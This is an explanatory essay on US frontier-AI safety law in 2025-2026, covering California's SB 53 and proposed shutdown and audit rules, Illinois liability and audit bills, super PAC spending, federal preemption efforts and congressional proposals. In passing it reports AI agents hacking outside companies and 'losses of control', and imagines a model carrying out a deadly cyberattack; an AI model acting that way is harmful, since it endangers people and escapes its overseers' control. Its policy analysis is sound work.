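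In August 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger law. One objection was that tougher rules would burden its smaller rivals, which have fewer staff to handle them. That objection is weak if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because the smaller rivals would be exempt, but it becomes a good one if legislators lower or remove that threshold.

### Was transparency a good place to start?

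*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law produces evidence for better rules, and it relies on the companies because they have much of the technical expertise. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, was one of the experts behind the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to go further than SB 53, with stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents reaching the government.

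This is a good argument for passing SB 53 in 2025, when the alternative was probably no law at all. The law let the state punish a company for breaking its own safety promises, filling a gap Amodei had identified a year earlier. But it relies much more on trust than on verification. Without audits, the attorney general depends heavily on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports to find out about broken promises.

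### California reconsiders

Newsom moved towards the critics' position after the hacking incidents. On September 18, 2026 he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state officials until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. He asked them to consider:

- placing independent auditors inside large developers' laboratories
- independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
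- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that covers the recent losses of control.

Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that required both a shutdown capability and annual audits. The order also set 2027 deadlines for implementing two new laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on AI auditors. California is therefore setting up a system of outside checks but does not yet require frontier developers to use it.

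According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations released on November 18 call for the state to set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, developers would have to report more incidents and prepare verified plans for containing or shutting down their models. The state would also have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

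The proposal would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order. Skipping the court would save time, but legislators would need to define an emergency carefully, since a mistaken order could cut off a service that millions of people use.

The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. Applying them to every company also makes the worry about small rivals much more serious than under SB 53. Legislators could reduce the burden by matching the tests to what a model can do, but someone would first have to assess the model.

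The legislature must approve these changes, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

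## How have companies, investors and Washington tried to limit state AI laws?

Opposition to state AI laws continued after SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from many lawsuits, technology investors funded attacks on a RAISE Act sponsor who was running for Congress, and the Trump administration tried to override state laws in court.

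### A shield against lawsuits

In April 2026 Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI was backing Illinois SB 3444. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced it in February, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The bill would have shielded the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

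Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Tolomia reported that the bill counted any model trained with more than $100 million of computing power as a frontier model, and that all its rules would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping ones.

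Normally, people harmed by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence. Recklessness is much harder to prove, because it generally means the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose a developer overlooks a safety test that its rivals all run, and its model then carries out a cyberattack that kills 150 hospital patients. Under SB 3444, the families would lose unless they could show the developer had known about the danger. If the same mistake killed 50 people and did little property damage, the shield would not apply and the families could sue for negligence. The bill would therefore have protected developers more in a larger disaster.

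An OpenAI spokesperson, Jamie Radice, told WIRED that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability, since a single judgment after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, and fear of one could keep useful products off the market. But SB 3444 required very little in return. It had no way to enforce the safety plans it imposed, according to Munis (2026) in the Fortune story *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

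Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that SB 3444's approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its state of mind typically does not affect its liability. She said the bill would have moved AI developers from the strict end of liability law to the lenient end. Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

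Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. That bill required developers to report incidents and publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It also made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

OpenAI soon backed away from the shield. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the shield and had been "silent" on that part of the bill, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. This account of what happened in April is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

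### Illinois requires audits instead

After changing its position, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. The new bill focused on catastrophic risk and was modeled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it also required a third-party audit. An early version of the RAISE Act had included audits too, but they were dropped because of industry opposition.

The bill, whose passage Zeff had reported for WIRED, became law in July. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until 2028. The damage threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion. Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, reported it as $1 million and said the whole law would start in 2028, but two law firms' summaries contradict both claims.

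*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, describes the annual audits that the act requires of large developers. Each developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls, explains every deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has broken the law before.

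TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The objection has some merit, because the act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and the field has few. But comparing a company's conduct with its written promises is easier than deciding whether a model is safe. The 2028 start also leaves time to develop standards.

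The law's main weakness is also that the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, said that a company could keep every promise in its framework and still release something risky. If a framework doesn't include testing for cyberattacks, the auditor cannot fault the company for failing to run the tests.

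Much of the industry opposed the bill despite the two endorsements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights lists the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also fought it. The House still passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, announced its support after the vote.

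OpenAI's support for SB 315 did not extend to every stronger state proposal. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Unlike an Illinois auditor, they would assess the danger itself and not just whether a company had kept its promises. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology companies over the proposal.

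### The campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a reported $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. By April 2026 the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future raised $25 million of its own in the first three months of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders.

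Brockman's role raised the question of whether the super PAC represented OpenAI. He gave it $25 million, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Obsolete also names Zeff as the writer of WIRED's February 2026 story based on an interview with Brockman about his political donations. OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC and that Brockman and his wife Anna act in a personal capacity. In a reply quoted by Obsolete, the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer said that a company can claim or disown personal donations as convenient.

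OpenAI confirmed to Transformer that its public affairs chief, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the super PAC Leading the Future was starting up, but said he had no current involvement. Leading the Future said its two leaders made all its decisions. It is fair to call the group a project of OpenAI's president and investors, but not of the company itself.

The super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was running for Congress in Manhattan and Hochul had not yet signed his RAISE Act. Zeff interviewed him that month. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the group wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would destroy their careers. Leading the Future replied that it favoured a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". Both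 accounts could be true, since the national framework it wanted would probably have overridden stricter state laws like Bores's.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and opposes federal preemption unless the federal rules are strong. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of them, Public First. Anthropic's executives and employees gave much of that super PAC's other money in the second quarter.

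Leading the Future, the super PAC that started the fight, spent $8 million against Bores, while groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him, more than twice as much, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future put its opponents' total at $21 million.

### What did his defeat show?

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to another state assemblymember, Micah Lasher. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

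The result shows that $19 million was not enough to win Bores the seat. It was not a vote against AI safety laws, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers. Nor does it show that the attacks on Bores worked. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had a reason to tell the story that way, because his group supports AI safety laws. Candidates also often gain support as voters learn who they are, and there is no way to know how Bores would have done without the advertising.

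If the campaign against Bores was meant to frighten other politicians, what they did suggests that it did not work very well. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it in May, at the height of the campaign. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate contest on the same day Bores lost, although the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill and he had openly attacked the super PACs' money. But lawmakers who quietly decided against writing a bill would leave no record.

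### The moratorium fails twice

A federal law overriding state AI laws would have made these fights unnecessary. The 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have lasted many generations of models, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. Senators opposed it for different reasons, and several Republicans wanted to protect state laws on children's safety.

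Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language. They considered passing it separately or attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the idea, writing that the country must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork". Congress again did not adopt the proposal.

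Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue partly that it would be costly, because developers release much the same model in every state but each state could require different paperwork. They also object to a few states setting rules for the whole country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York hold about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, so companies are likely to follow those states' rules everywhere. People in the other 47 states would then live under rules their own representatives never voted on.

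The cost argument is weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as variations on one template that has become a de facto national standard. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours even though California allows 15 days. OpenAI has endorsed this approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which cover subjects as different as hiring software and fake nude images and have no common template.

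The argument about who should decide is better, but it supports a federal law rather than a moratorium. Neither attempt in 2025 would have replaced the state laws it blocked with a federal safety rule, so there could have been no national standard for frontier models for ten years.

### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also cannot receive certain money from BEAD, the federal program for expanding broadband access.

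WIRED had obtained a draft of the order in November. The draft proposed suing states whose laws violated federal law on subjects such as free speech and interstate commerce. Gizmodo credited WIRED but did not name the reporter, so it is unclear from Gizmodo's account whether Zeff wrote the story.

Both theories would be hard to use against the frontier laws. A company could argue that SB 53 violates its free speech rights by forcing it to publish statements about risk, but courts often allow governments to require factual disclosures from businesses. The interstate commerce theory is probably weaker, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

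Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

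The administration has come closest to a victory in Colorado. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court, but Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, although Colorado had already delayed the original act because of doubts within the state.

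The department has since supported another xAI lawsuit, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban. The Colorado and Minnesota laws have little in common with SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and there is no known federal lawsuit against any of those three.

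The order did not stop other states from acting either. Six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What is Congress considering now?

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones.

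They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits among the bill's requirements. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 315. States could still make rules for companies that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases.

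Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* had predicted in May that Illinois would make audits the minimum requirement for any federal deal. It argued that each stronger state law gives safety advocates more to lose, so they demand more before accepting preemption. The July bill fits that prediction. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders, urging them not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

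Trahan's latest version, from November 19, replaces a uniform rule with "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress required an audit every two years, for instance, Illinois could keep its annual audits, but the federal rule would override a state law that required one every five years. Under an ordinary national standard, Illinois would lose its annual audits too. Floor preemption does not give companies the single set of rules they have asked for, and somebody would have to decide which of two different rules is stronger.

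By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
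| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and liability when models take unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would do the opposite of SB 3444 and make developers liable for what their models do. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's new version, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

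The stronger state laws are only one possible reason for this change. AI agents hacked outside companies over the summer, and Democrats won the House in November. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January, but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.
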